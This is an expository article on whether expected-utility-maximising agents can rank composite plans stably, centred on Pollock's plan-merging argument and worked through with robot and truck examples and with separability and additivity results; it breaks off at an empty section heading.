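# Whether utility-maximising AI agents can hold stable preferences over composite plans

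## Plans, expected value and stable preference

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, company or machine, should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring about. Under expected utility theory, the prevailing account, the agent weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and takes the option with the highest total. Most textbook cases concern one choice among a few separate options. But an agent that operates for any length of time has many aims at once and pursues them through plans, which it can extend, combine and break up. The philosopher John Pollock argued that ranking by expected value, which may work for separate options, fails for plans of this kind.

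Pollock worked at the University of Arizona on OSCAR, a software architecture for an agent that would form beliefs, make plans and carry them out. Hitchcock (1999), in *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality*, described the project's aim as building a person. In 2006, in the article *Against Optimality* and the book *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock argued at length that an agent should choose plans rather than single actions, but cannot choose them just by comparing their expected values, because a plan that loses a comparison can win it after being merged with an unrelated plan. Pollock (2000), in *Locally Global Planning*, traced this objection to his own work of 1992 and 1995. His list of *Publications* (2013) gives the 1995 work as the book *Cognitive Carpentry*. This history doesn't quite fit Hitchcock's summary of that book, in which a rational agent adopts whichever plan scores at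 least as well as every rival under consideration, which is close to the rule Pollock came to attack.

The difficulty may never arise for a machine with one narrow job. Pollock concedes that simply comparing plans might work for a mail-delivery robot, whose designer can fix the list of plans in advance. He contrasts this with a rover on a little-known planet, which acquires new goals as it goes along, such as finding shelter when it sees a sandstorm coming. Such an agent makes many small plans at different times for different ends, and Pollock considers 300 a realistic number. There are about 10^90 ways of combining 300 plans, far too many to inspect. The agent therefore has to judge plans a few at a time, and it needs some assurance that those judgements will still hold when it combines the plans.

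### Preference and expected value

A preference is a comparison between two options. An agent weakly prefers A to B if it ranks A at least as high as B. If it also ranks B at least as high as A, it is indifferent between them; otherwise, it strictly prefers A. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely something is. Some versions of the theory use objective chances as probabilities, and others use the agent's own degrees of belief.

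Pollock writes the expected value of an action A as

EV(A) = Σ U(O) × prob(O/A),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes O, U(O) is the utility of an outcome, and prob(O/A) is its probability if the agent does A. The outcomes must exclude one another and between them cover every possibility. "Expected utility" is the more common name for the same sum.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an agent choosing between £100 for certain and a lottery ticket with a 20% chance of £1000 and an 80% chance of nothing. If the agent's utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for £100 and 4 for £1000, the ticket has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The certain £100 has a utility of 1, so the agent should take it. This is true even though the ticket pays £200 on average, because the agent values £1000 only four times as much as £100.

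The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that the formula can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the agent starts with utilities and probabilities and works out what to prefer. On the second, preferences come first, and the utilities and probabilities represent them. Pollock takes the first reading. In *Thinking about Acting*, he argues that no real agent could compute its values from a stock of preferences. The second reading rests on a theorem about conditions on preferences, called axioms.

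### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known set of axioms in 1944. Their axioms concern lotteries, options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. There are four in the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks at least one as high as the other, so that no pair lacks a comparison.
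- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some chance of A with C as the alternative is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent mixes each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, their order stays as it was.

Continuity is the least intuitive of these, but the £100 agent illustrates it. A ticket with a one-in-four chance of £1000 would have an expected utility of 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the agent would be indifferent between that ticket and the certain £100. The ticket on offer has only a one-in-five chance, so its expected utility is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and the agent prefers the £100.

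If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for one quantity. A statement like "this plan has value 10" therefore has no meaning without a baseline. When an agent has no other plans, Pollock uses the natural baseline of doing nothing.

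Many arguments that an agent should obey the axioms are coherence arguments. They are meant to show that an agent whose preferences break an axiom will choose something worse than it could have had.

### Plans and what they are made of

A plan is a group of actions, possibly conditional on circumstances, that the agent chooses or rejects as a unit. One of Pollock's two reasons for treating actions this way is that they can interfere with each other. Suppose a delivery vehicle has a low battery. If it considers each question separately, it may do best to recharge before it delivers a package and to use the cheapest charging station. But if that station is on the far side of town, and other errands there would occupy the vehicle for the rest of the afternoon, it may do better to deliver first or to pay more for a nearer station.

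Actions can also be better in combination than alone. Pollock imagines a one-ton truck and two loads to move, a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Carrying both at once might damage the springs, but may still be better than carrying only the gold or only the silver. If there is time, making two trips, one for each load, would be better still, but an agent that only compares single trips will never discover this.

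Unlike actions in classical decision theory, plans have an internal structure. A subplan is a plan that is part of a larger one. Merging plans P and Q produces a single plan, P+Q, that includes the steps of both. The expected value of P+Q may be equal to, higher than or lower than the sum of the plans' separate expected values, depending on how the steps affect one another.

Merging plans is different from the mixing in the independence axiom, though the two are easy to confuse. When an agent mixes two lotteries, it gets only one of them, chosen by chance. When it merges two plans, it sets out to do both, so the steps of one can make the other harder or more expensive to carry out, or make its goal pointless. The independence axiom doesn't restrict these effects, so an agent can satisfy all four axioms even if how much it values a plan depends heavily on what else it is going to do.

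A local plan is limited in scope and leaves open what the agent does outside that scope, while a universal plan covers every situation for the rest of the agent's existence. The formal counterpart of a universal plan is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state or history the agent may face. The term "policy" comes from Markov decision planning, which represents the world as a set of states and gives the probability that each action will move the world from one state to another. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions.

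In an uncertain world, the same policy can lead to many trajectories, and its expected value is the probability-weighted average of their values. A local plan does not determine an expected value by itself, because much of each trajectory depends on things the plan doesn't specify. Anyone who assigns an expected value to a local plan therefore assumes something about the rest of the trajectory, usually that the agent does nothing else or that the rest makes no difference.

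### The office robot

Pollock describes an office robot told to copy a document and deliver the copy to either of two offices. He gives no figures, so those in the table are illustrative. A delivery is worth 12, minus 2 for the trip to office 1 or 4 for the trip to office 2. The robot can also recharge its battery, which has a net value of 5. Doing nothing is worth 0.

| Plan | What the robot does | Expected value |
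|---|---|---|
| P1 | Copies the document and takes it to office 1 | 12 − 2 = 10 |
| P2 | Copies the document and takes it to office 2 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| P3 | Recharges its battery | 5 |
| P1+P2 | Takes a copy to each office | 12 − 2 − 4 = 6 |

The last row shows why the robot has to choose between P1 and P2. It could visit both offices, but the second copy brings no further benefit and the extra trip lowers the expected value. Pollock says that two plans compete weakly if their merger has a lower expected value than at least one of them, and here the merger has a lower expected value than either.

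These figures assume that delivery is certain. If the robot delivers to office 1 with probability p, and the 2 for the trip is subtracted whether or not it succeeds, P1 is worth 12p − 2. At p = 0.9 this is 8.8, which is more than the 8 for a certain delivery to office 2. P1 is worth more whenever p is above 5/6.

All three basic plans are local. Suppose the robot distinguishes four places, three conditions of the task (copy not yet made, copy in hand, copy delivered) and two levels of battery charge, giving 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states. A policy in its simplest form specifies an action for each state, while P1 covers only the few states the robot passes through on its way from the copier to office 1. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, from the robot's first state to its last.

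### Three meanings of "stable"

In one sense, an agent's preferences might be called stable if they contain no cycles, meaning that it never prefers plan A to B, B to C and C to A. Any agent that ranks a fixed set of plans by giving each a single number meets this condition, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, C cannot score higher than A.

A more demanding condition is that adding other plans does not change the ranking of two subplans. If the robot ranks P1 above P2, it should still favour office 1 when it is also going to recharge its battery, water the plants and collect the post. Decision theorists call a general form of this property separability.

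Stability can also mean that the agent keeps to its choice while carrying it out. A robot is unstable in this sense if it sets off for office 1, then turns round halfway and heads for office 2 when nothing has happened to justify the change. By contrast, when Pollock's rover discovers that sand of a certain colour is loose and plots a detour, its beliefs have changed, but its preferences may not have.

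An agent may keep to a plan because at every step it still prefers to continue, a property known as dynamic consistency, or because it treats the matter as settled. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that treating the matter as settled is part of having a plan. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* reports his view, someone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up. Bratman, Israel and Martha Pollack (1988), in *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning*, applied a similar idea to the design of agents with limited time to think, whose existing plans reduce how much further reasoning they must do. Plans also last longer if they commit the agent to less. In *Planning Agents*, John Pollock (not to be confused with Pollack) recommends deciding to do something "this afternoon" rather than at 3:07:13 PM, so that a new goal disrupts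 as little earlier planning as possible.

An agent's preferences over whole plans can be free of cycles even when its preference between two parts of a plan depends on what else the plan includes. Pollock remarks that a dish of vanilla ice cream loses much of its value if one's other plans involve eating a dill pickle first. Suppose that ice cream is worth 6 to someone, cheese 4 and the pickle 1, and that eating the pickle first reduces the value of ice cream to 2 but leaves cheese at 4. The four possible meals then have the values 6 (ice cream), 5 (pickle and cheese), 4 (cheese) and 3 (pickle and ice cream). This ranking contains no cycle, but the person prefers ice cream to cheese only if they haven't eaten the pickle first.

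An orderly ranking also does not guarantee that an agent will follow through on its plans. Suppose the robot's value of 5 from recharging is a benefit of 8 minus an effort of 3, and the robot triples the weight of effort when it is time to act. At noon it prefers recharging at six o'clock, which it values at 5, to not recharging, which it values at 0. At six it values recharging at 8 − 9 = −1, so it puts it off. Its ranking is free of cycles at both times, and the values of unrelated plans may still add up. Conversely, a robot that follows Bratman's pattern could have cyclic preferences over three plans and still finish whichever one it took up first, because it does not reconsider its choice, so an observer would see no sign of the cycle.

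## Pollock's argument that merging reverses comparisons

Pollock uses "classical decision theory" to mean the tradition of Ramsey, Savage, and von Neumann and Morgenstern, in which an agent performs whichever available action has the highest expected value. He observes that researchers who build planning software usually keep this rule but apply it to plans instead of actions. He calls this simple plan-based decision theory, and it is the target of his argument about merging.

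### Why choose plans rather than actions

The truck with its ton of gold and ton of silver is the clearest case for choosing plans. Pollock gives no figures, but suppose that delivering the gold is worth 10, delivering the silver is worth 6, and each trip loses 1. Loading both at once has a 50% chance of breaking the springs, which would be a loss of 8, so the expected loss from damage is 4.

| What the agent does | Expected value |
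|---|---|
| Carries only the gold | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Carries only the silver | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Carries both in one trip | 10 + 6 − 1 − 4 = 11 |
| Makes two trips, one for each load | 10 + 6 − 2 = 14 |

An agent that compares single trips will load everything at once, because 11 is more than 9 or 5. Pollock concludes that carrying the gold alone is good only because it is part of a good plan, and that the agent should therefore evaluate the plan.

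Appealing to classical decision theory is therefore not enough to justify ranking plans by expected value. The two theories prescribe different actions for the driver, so at least one of them must be wrong.

A defender of the classical theory might answer that 9 is the wrong value for the trip with the gold, because that trip leads to a total of 14 if the agent is going to come back for the silver. Pollock anticipates this objection. He allows that an action may have no definite expected value in isolation, but replies that classical decision theory then cannot be applied to the problem at all. McDermott (2008), in *Are Plans Necessary?*, takes up the same dispute over whether an agent's options are the actions it could perform now or are generally plans extending into the future. But evaluating plans instead of actions does not remove the difficulty altogether, since local plans have it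 too.

### When plans compete

An agent only has to choose between plans that compete, since it can adopt both if they don't. Two plans compete strongly if carrying out one makes it impossible to carry out the other. The truck cannot deliver the same gold twice, so the plan to carry both loads together competes strongly with the plan to carry the gold alone. The office robot's plans P1 and P2 do not compete strongly, because it could visit both offices. They do compete weakly, since visiting both is worth only 6. In symbols, P and Q compete weakly if

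EV(P+Q) < max(EV(P), EV(Q)).

Two plans can interfere with each other without competing in this sense. If they are worth 10 and 5 separately and 12 together, combining them loses 3, but the agent still does better with both than with either alone.

In classical decision theory, an agent chooses one option from a list of alternatives. Weak competition doesn't produce such a list, because it is not transitive. A can compete with B, and B with C, without A competing with C. Pollock's example is a wedding that calls for something borrowed and something blue, but not two of either. If the options are a borrowed brooch, a borrowed blue handkerchief and a blue ribbon, the brooch competes with the handkerchief because both are borrowed, and the handkerchief competes with the ribbon because both are blue. But the brooch and the ribbon don't compete, because one is the borrowed thing and the other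 is the blue thing.

Suppose the brooch and the ribbon are worth 5 each and 10 together, while the handkerchief is worth 8 alone but only 7 as a pair with either of the others. Someone who listed the handkerchief and everything that competes with it, and then took the best single item, would choose the handkerchief, worth 8, and miss the pair worth 10. The truck example has the same structure, although the competition there is strong. Carrying both loads at once competes with carrying the gold alone and with carrying the silver alone, but those two plans do not compete with each other.

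Pollock therefore restates the classical rule as a test for one plan at a time. Under this test, it is rational to adopt a plan if and only if none of its weak competitors has a higher expected value.

### The argument step by step

Pollock then argues that an agent following this adoption rule could hardly ever adopt anything. His reasoning has five steps:

1. It is rational to adopt a plan only if no competitor has a higher expected value.
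2. Given almost any local plan and an inferior competitor, there is a way to enlarge the competitor with a plan for some unrelated goal, so that it still competes but now has the higher expected value.
3. So it is hardly ever rational to adopt a local plan.
4. Agents in a complex world can construct only local plans.
5. So it is hardly ever rational for such agents to adopt any plan. This is absurd, and the adoption rule must be wrong.

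The office robot shows how the second step works. Delivery to office 1 (P1) is worth 10, delivery to office 2 (P2) is worth 8, and the unrelated errand of recharging (P3) is worth 5. P2+P3 is therefore worth 13, which is more than P1, so the robot is not allowed to adopt P1. But it is not allowed to adopt P2+P3 either, because P1+P3 is worth 15. If the robot could also collect the post, worth another 3, then P2+P3 and the post would be worth 16, more than P1+P3. Each time, only one of the two plans being compared gains a new errand. We can call this one-sided merging, as opposed to two-sided merging, which adds the same plan to both.

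The enlarged plans must still compete with the plans they overtake, and in this example they do. Delivering to both offices is worth 6, or 11 with recharging. That is less than the 13 for P2+P3, so P2+P3 competes weakly with P1. It is also less than the 15 for P1+P3, so P1+P3 competes weakly with P2+P3.

However, a plan that competes with another may stop competing with it when enlarged. Suppose the second copy had some use, so that delivering to both offices was worth 9. P1 and P2 would still compete, since 9 is less than 10. But delivering to both offices and recharging would be worth 14, more than the 13 for P2+P3, so P2+P3 would not compete with P1 and the robot could adopt P1.

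In general, let P3 add a fixed amount c to any plan it joins. P2+P3 overtakes P1 if EV(P2) + c > EV(P1). Once it has done so, it still competes with P1 only if

EV(P1+P2) + c < EV(P2) + c,

which reduces to EV(P1+P2) < EV(P2). So the merger of the two original plans must be worth less than the *inferior* one, whereas weak competition only guarantees that it is worth less than the better one. Pollock says that the enlarged plan will still compete if P3 is "well chosen", but when EV(P1+P2) is 9, no plan that just adds a fixed amount will do, however valuable it is.

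This gap probably does little harm to the argument. If two plans compete strongly, adding an errand to one still leaves the robot unable to carry out both. Most plans have many strong competitors, because a plan that needs the robot in one place at three o'clock competes strongly with every plan that needs it somewhere else at that time.

The second step also requires an unrelated goal, or a combination of them, worth more than the gap between the two plans. For the robot the gap is 2, so recharging is enough, but an errand worth 1 would not be enough on its own. Pollock's planetary rover keeps acquiring unrelated goals, and its designers could not avoid this by giving it a standing goal such as "always avoid sandstorms". If the rover were caught in one storm, it would have failed at that goal for good and would have no reason to shelter from the next.

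### No preference reverses

Pollock writes that merging can generally reverse a comparison between two plans. But when the robot's eight possible combinations of plans are put in order, nothing has reversed:

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| P1+P3 | 15 |
| P2+P3 | 13 |
| P1+P2+P3 | 11 |
| P1 | 10 |
| P2 | 8 |
| P1+P2 | 6 |
| P3 | 5 |
| Nothing | 0 |

The robot prefers P1 to P2, and it prefers P2+P3 to P1. It can hold both preferences at once because they compare different pairs of options, just as someone can prefer £10 to £8 and £13 to £10. The order also contains no cycle. One-sided merging therefore gives no reason to think that an expected-value maximiser has incoherent preferences.

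There may be no best plan. If there were always another errand to add, every plan would have a better competitor. Someone who could name any whole number and receive that many pounds would face the same problem. Their preferences would be perfectly orderly, since they always prefer more money to less, but whatever number they named, a larger one would have been better. A rule that allows only the best choice would therefore rule out every number.

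The adoption rule also goes wrong when there is a best plan. Of the eight plans in the table, P1+P3 is the best, and the robot may adopt it. The robot may also adopt P3, the recharging part, by itself, because no other plan competes with it. Office 1 is the right place to take the copy, but the robot may not adopt P1, the delivery part, by itself, because P2+P3 competes with P1 and is worth more. This problem arises with three simple plans and doesn't depend on an endless supply of errands.

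The adoption rule assumes that an agent should adopt a plan only if no competitor is better, and that "better" means "has a higher expected value". Pollock concludes that the second assumption is at fault, but dropping the first would also remove the absurd result. In the game with the whole numbers, the sensible response is to name a large number, and it would be odd to decide instead that more money is not better. A robot could likewise still measure plans by expected value and adopt one that is good enough. Pollock's own theory ultimately changes both assumptions. Under it, an agent judges a plan by what it adds to the agent's other plans and no longer searches for an optimum.

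Another repair is to count only the competitors that the agent has thought of. Hitchcock attributed a rule of this kind to *Cognitive Carpentry*. The list of competitors is then finite, and some plan always comes top. But the robot's behaviour would then depend on the order in which it thought of plans. If it had thought only of P1 and P2, it would set off for office 1. On thinking of P2+P3, it would turn round and head for office 2, and on thinking of P1+P3, it would turn round again. Its ranking of the eight plans would never change, yet it would keep turning round because of an errand that has no bearing on where the copy should go. This instability is real, but it comes from how the robot applies its preferences rather than from the preferences themselves.

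### Limits of time and resources

A robot has time for only a limited number of errands. If the office robot works an eight-hour shift and every errand takes at least five minutes, it can run at most 96. Long before it reaches that limit, the time and battery charge that another errand uses may outweigh its benefit. If the robot has only finitely many plans to choose from, at least one of them has no better alternative.

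Pollock objects that plans can be arbitrarily complex, and that an agent that can construct one plan for a goal can usually construct infinitely many. This is true, but it doesn't show that there is no best plan. The robot could take any number of pointless detours on its way to office 1, and the direct route would still be best. For there to be no best plan, it must be possible to go on improving plans forever.

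One of Pollock's own puzzles shows how limits can stop the enlargement. A table holds 300 blocks, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs $2 and sends a robot arm to try to remove its block, and each block removed earns $100. Each block has a 50% chance of being greasy. The arm always removes a clean block but has only a 10% chance of removing a greasy one. The player has 300 chances to press a button and, between presses, may pay $1 to see which blocks are left. Everyone Pollock asked soon found the best plan, which is to press each button once and never pay to look.

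The first press of any button has a 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 chance of removing the block, so it is worth 0.55 × 100 − 2 = $53. Pressing the same button again without looking helps only if the block was greasy, the first attempt failed and the second succeeds. This has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045, so the second press is worth $2.50. Even if the player looks and sees that the block is still there, another press is worth only 0.1 × 100 − 2 = $8. Since presses are limited, the player should use each one on a new button, for a total of 300 × 53 = $15,900.

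The enlargement would still end if the limit on presses were removed. For a player who never looks, the nth press of a button (after the first) is worth 5 × 0.9^(n−1) − 2 dollars, which is slightly positive at the ninth press but negative at the tenth.

But the adoption rule still fails even when there is a best plan. The plan of pressing button 1 once, worth $53, competes strongly with a plan that uses all 300 presses on the other buttons, pressing one of them twice and the rest once. That plan is worth 299 × 53 + 2.50 = $15,849.50, so the rule does not allow the player to adopt the plan of pressing button 1, even though doing so is part of the best plan. Finite resources guarantee that some plan passes the test, but it may be one that uses up everything the agent has, or in the extreme case a universal plan.

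Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, conceded that "optimal" would be well defined if an agent could always choose from a manageably small, finite set of plans. He thought this possible only in what planning researchers call toy problems, where the designer decides in advance which actions and conditions matter. He argued that in other problems an agent could not be expected to find the best plan even if one existed, and that a theory that requires the impossible cannot be a correct theory of rationality. Some philosophers would reply that a theory of rationality describes an ideal agent with unlimited memory and computing power. Pollock found it hard to see the use of such a theory, since he wanted to know how a real agent should decide.

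Pollock sometimes conflates whether there is a best plan with whether an agent can find it. He points out that a sophisticated agent's reasoning may never end, and suggests that the agent may therefore keep producing better plans without limit. But if there are only finitely many plans, the agent can improve on its current one only a finite number of times, however long it reasons. For a robot with a fixed shift and a fixed set of possible errands, there is a best plan, and the practical difficulty is finding it.

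### Forbidding merged plans

A simpler response is that P2+P3 should never have been an option. It combines two unrelated plans, so perhaps it isn't a proper object of choice. If the robot could choose only between P1 and P2, it would adopt P1.

Pollock replies that this would also rule out the right answer in the truck case. The agent should carry the gold on one trip and the silver on another, but that plan also merges two plans with unrelated goals. Without it, the agent would be back to carrying both loads at once. Calling the deliveries related because they use the same truck would not help, since the office robot's delivery and recharging would then be related too, because they use the same robot.

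This is a good reply to a complete ban on merging, but the ban is stronger than it needs to be. In one example, the agent compares making two trips with making one trip for both loads, and both plans cover the gold and the silver. In the other, it compares P2+P3 with P1, which doesn't cover the battery. The agent can therefore allow merged plans as long as it doesn't compare them with plans that cover less.

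### Comparing plans of equal scope

Under this proposal, an agent compares two plans only if they settle the same questions. P1 and P2 both settle where the copy goes, so the robot may compare them, and P1 scores higher, 10 to 8. P1+P3 and P2+P3 both settle where the copy goes and whether the robot recharges, and P1+P3 scores higher, 15 to 13. The robot never compares P1 with P2+P3. Making one trip and making two trips with the truck both settle how the gold and the silver travel, and making two trips scores higher, 14 to 11, as Pollock wanted. His reply about the gold and silver therefore doesn't count against this proposal.

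Restricting comparisons in this way also shows that P1 is ambiguous in the original argument. It could mean "deliver to office 1 and do not recharge", in which case its value is 10 and it is worse than P2+P3. Rejecting it is then reasonable, because a robot choosing between the two should go to office 2 and recharge. P1 could also mean "deliver to office 1", with the recharging still undecided. Rejecting it would then be absurd, since office 1 is the better destination, but its value would be 10 if the robot doesn't recharge and 15 if it does. The original argument combines the fixed value of 10 from the first reading with the absurdity of rejecting P1 from the second.

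Game theorists avoid this ambiguity by defining a strategy as a specification of a move for every situation in which the player might have to choose, so any two strategies for the same player have equal scope. Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, argues that the concept of strategy already covers the plans of ideal agents. For agents with limited cognitive powers, he thinks that constructing the decision problem is as important as finding the best move. The robot also has to construct its decision problem, by deciding which questions its plans should settle before it can compare plans of equal scope.

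There may be no obvious place to stop adding questions. Adam Morton, reviewing Pollock's *Thinking about Acting*, notes that the value of doing A usually differs greatly from the value of doing A and B, and asks which Bs an agent should include. On Morton's reading of Pollock, a traveller buying a paperback at an airport should treat each book as part of a larger plan, and compare those plans against an outline for a large part of their life. Nobody chooses a book this way, and the comparison would probably take longer than the traveller has before the flight.

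If two plans kept the same order at every scope, the agent could compare them at whichever scope was most convenient. The robot could decide about the delivery without considering its battery, and its choice would still be right once it did. Pollock doubted in 2000 that local plans generally behave this way, because their values depend on the other plans an agent has adopted. In 2006 Pollock raised the same problem for planners that compute a complete policy for a small problem, because the best policy for a larger problem may not contain the best policy for the smaller one. Requiring equal scope does not prevent these reversals. In the office, recharging adds 5 to either delivery, so office 1 stays ahead. But if the only charging station were next to office 2, a robot that was going to recharge anyway might do better to take the copy there.

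## When adding the same plan to both sides changes the order

Suppose the only charger is next to office 2. Recharging is then worth 3 less than usual after a delivery to office 1, because the robot has to cross the building again, and 1 more than usual after a delivery to office 2. Each plan on its own is worth what it was before.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| P1 (office 1) | 12 − 2 | 10 |
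| P2 (office 2) | 12 − 4 | 8 |
| P1+P3 (office 1, then recharge) | 10 + 5 − 3 | 12 |
| P2+P3 (office 2, then recharge) | 8 + 5 + 1 | 14 |

The robot prefers P1 to P2, but it prefers P2+P3 to P1+P3. The plans in each comparison settle the same questions. Adding P3 to both plans, a two-sided merge, has therefore reversed the order of the two deliveries, which one-sided merging never did.

Whether this happens depends on how the plans affect one another. Let I(P, Q) be the amount by which the value of a merger exceeds the sum of its parts:

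I(P, Q) = EV(P+Q) − EV(P) − EV(Q).

This is positive if the plans help each other and negative if they get in each other's way. If the agent prefers P1 to P2, adding P3 to both reverses the preference exactly when

I(P2, P3) − I(P1, P3) > EV(P1) − EV(P2).

For the robot, the left side is 1 − (−3) = 4 and the right side is 2. The value of P3 doesn't appear on either side. In one-sided merging, the extra errand had to be worth more than the gap between the two plans, but here an almost worthless errand can reverse the order if it combines much better with one plan than with the other. Plans can also interfere badly without reversing the order. If recharging took an extra 3 off the total value after either delivery, office 1 would still be ahead by 2. And if I is always zero, as Pollock later presumes unless there is reason to think otherwise, the order never reverses.

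### Separability

In *Separability*, Weirich (2015) treats a whole as a list of parts, each of which can take different values. A group of parts is separable from the others if the order of the options for that group matches the order of the wholes that contain them, whatever fixed values the other parts have.

The robot's plans have a delivery part (nowhere, office 1 or office 2) and a battery part (recharge or not). Office 1 is better without recharging and office 2 is better with it, so the delivery part is not separable from the battery part. But the battery part is separable from the delivery part, because recharging always raises the total, from 0 to 5 if the robot goes nowhere, from 10 to 12 if it goes to office 1, and from 8 to 14 if it goes to office 2.

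Separability can hold in one direction only, so the order in which an agent settles two questions may matter. The robot gets 14 if it decides to recharge and then picks the better office, but 12 if it picks the better office without considering the battery and then decides to recharge.

Recharging adds a different amount of utility in each case, but separability only requires that the order stay the same. Weirich makes this point with baskets of fruit. An extra apple adds less utility when a basket contains more bananas, but more apples are always better.

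The order has to be the same in every context and also match the order of the parts taken by themselves. Weirich imagines someone who prefers less pepper to more when tasting it alone, but prefers two dashes to one with either a carrot salad or a beet salad. This person's preference about pepper doesn't depend on which salad it is, yet testing pepper by itself would give the wrong order for both salads. An agent that evaluates each local plan as if it were going to do nothing else risks the same error.

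Each part of an option can be separable by itself even when a group of parts is not. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who prefers a central flat of 50 m² to a beach flat of 40 m² if both cost £500, but has the opposite preference if both cost £400. Other things being equal, this person might still always prefer a larger flat, a beach location and a lower price. Each part would then be separable by itself, which is called weak separability. But size and location together are not separable from price, because the price affects how the person trades size against location. Strong separability requires every group of parts to be separable from the rest.

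### When the values of the parts add up

The value of a whole is additive if each option for each part can be given a number so that the value of the whole is always the sum of those numbers. If 40 m² counts for 1, a central location for 2 and a rent of £500 for −1, a flat with all three is worth 2. Additivity implies strong separability, because parts that two wholes have in common add the same amount to both sums and so don't affect which whole is worth more.

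Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that the implication also runs the other way under certain conditions. An agent's order of wholes has an additive representation, meaning that some assignment of numbers to the parts gives sums in the right order, if:

- its preferences over wholes are complete and transitive;
- at least three parts matter to it;
- every group of parts is separable from the rest;
- the parts vary enough to produce what Weirich calls a "rich array" of wholes, with a further technical condition if the combinations are uncountably infinite.

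Checking every group would take a lot of work, since ten parts form 1,022 groups, not counting the empty group and the whole. William Gorman showed that if some overlapping groups are separable, others must be too. For example, suppose that delivery and battery together are separable from the post, and that battery and post together are separable from the delivery. Under Gorman's conditions, every group of these three parts is then separable.

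With only two parts, separability leaves too much open. Suppose the robot can deliver up to two documents and collect up to two parcels, and the combinations have these values:

| | No parcels | 1 parcel | 2 parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 document | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 documents | 4 | 6 | 8 |

More documents are always better, and so are more parcels, so each part is separable from the other. One parcel is worth 2 and one document is worth 1. Once the robot has one of each, a second parcel brings the total value to 7, and a second document brings it to 6. If a plan's value were the sum of the values of its parts, these two comparisons would imply that two parcels are better than two documents. But two documents are worth 4 and two parcels only 3, so no numbers assigned to the parts can reproduce this order when added.

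Debreu's result for two parts therefore needs a further condition, double cancellation. If (A1, B1) is at least as good as (A2, B2), and (A2, B3) is at least as good as (A3, B1), then (A1, B3) must be at least as good as (A3, B2). Adding the first two inequalities and cancelling A2 and B1 gives the third. With three or more parts, this condition is unnecessary because the separability of larger groups already constrains how the agent trades one part for another.

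An agent's order over outcomes can have an additive representation even if the utilities it uses under risk aren't additive. Bacchus and Grove (1995), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, describe an agent with a utility of 5 for being healthy and wealthy, 2 for health alone, 1 for wealth alone and 0 for neither. Adding 2 for health and 1 for wealth gives totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which put the outcomes in the same order. But if the agent has a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, its expected utility is (5 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2 when the two are independent and (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 when they always occur together. With additive utilities, the correlation would make no difference. An agent can ignore whether the results of several uncertain plans tend to occur together only if its utilities are additive in this stronger sense.

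### Interaction through probability and through value

One plan can change how much another adds to expected value by changing the probability or the utility of the other plan's results.

Suppose the route to office 1 is short but includes a steep ramp, while the route to office 2 is long and flat. With a full battery, the robot always arrives, so P1 is worth 10 and P2 is worth 8, as before. Another errand, moving a heavy box, is worth 6 but drains the battery. Afterwards the robot has only a 50% chance of getting up the ramp, though it can still reach office 2. Moving the box and going to office 1 is worth 6 + 0.5 × 12 − 2 = 10, while moving the box and going to office 2 is worth 6 + 12 − 4 = 14. Adding the errand to both plans therefore reverses their order, even though utilities are additive and a successful delivery is always worth 12.

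The charger example works in the same way, except that the changed probabilities are 0 and 1. The extra journey is certain if the robot combines P1 with recharging, and doesn't happen if it carries out either plan alone. Interactions between plans can also be helpful. Foulser et al. (1991), in *A Quantitative Theory for Plan Merging*, studied how combining plans can make them more efficient to carry out, and gave exact and approximate algorithms for finding the most efficient merger.

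The value of a result can depend on what else the agent does, even when every action is certain to succeed. Russell and Holden (2010), in *Handling Goal Utility Dependencies in a Satisfiability Framework*, suggest that an image and a rock sample from the same site should be worth more to a planetary rover together than separately, because the pair gives better scientific coverage. They give no figures for this case, but suppose an image of site A is worth 6, an image of site B is worth 5, a sample from site B is worth 3, and having both an image and a sample from one site adds 4. The rover prefers the image of A to the image of B. But if it is going to take the sample from B anyway, it should prefer the image of B, since 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 is more than 6 + 3 = 9.

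The image and the sample of site B are complements, like the left and right shoes in Benton's *Partial Satisfaction Planning* (2012). Goals can also be substitutes. Benton points out that two cars are worth less than the sum of their separate values. Russell and Holden describe a buyer who wants one set of chairs and would be harmed by more, because extra sets take up space and create hazards.

The kind of interaction can depend on how one describes the outcomes. In one of Weirich's examples, a person with poor security gains wealth and publicity, and is worse off because kidnapping becomes more likely. With good security, the extra wealth would make the person better off. If the outcomes are only levels of wealth and security, the value of one depends on the other. If they also specify whether the person is kidnapped, wealth and security affect the probability of kidnapping, while how bad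 kidnapping is can stay the same.

In all these examples, the plans affect one another. Whether adding an unrelated plan to both sides can reverse the order depends on the agent's attitude to risk.

### One utility function over wholes

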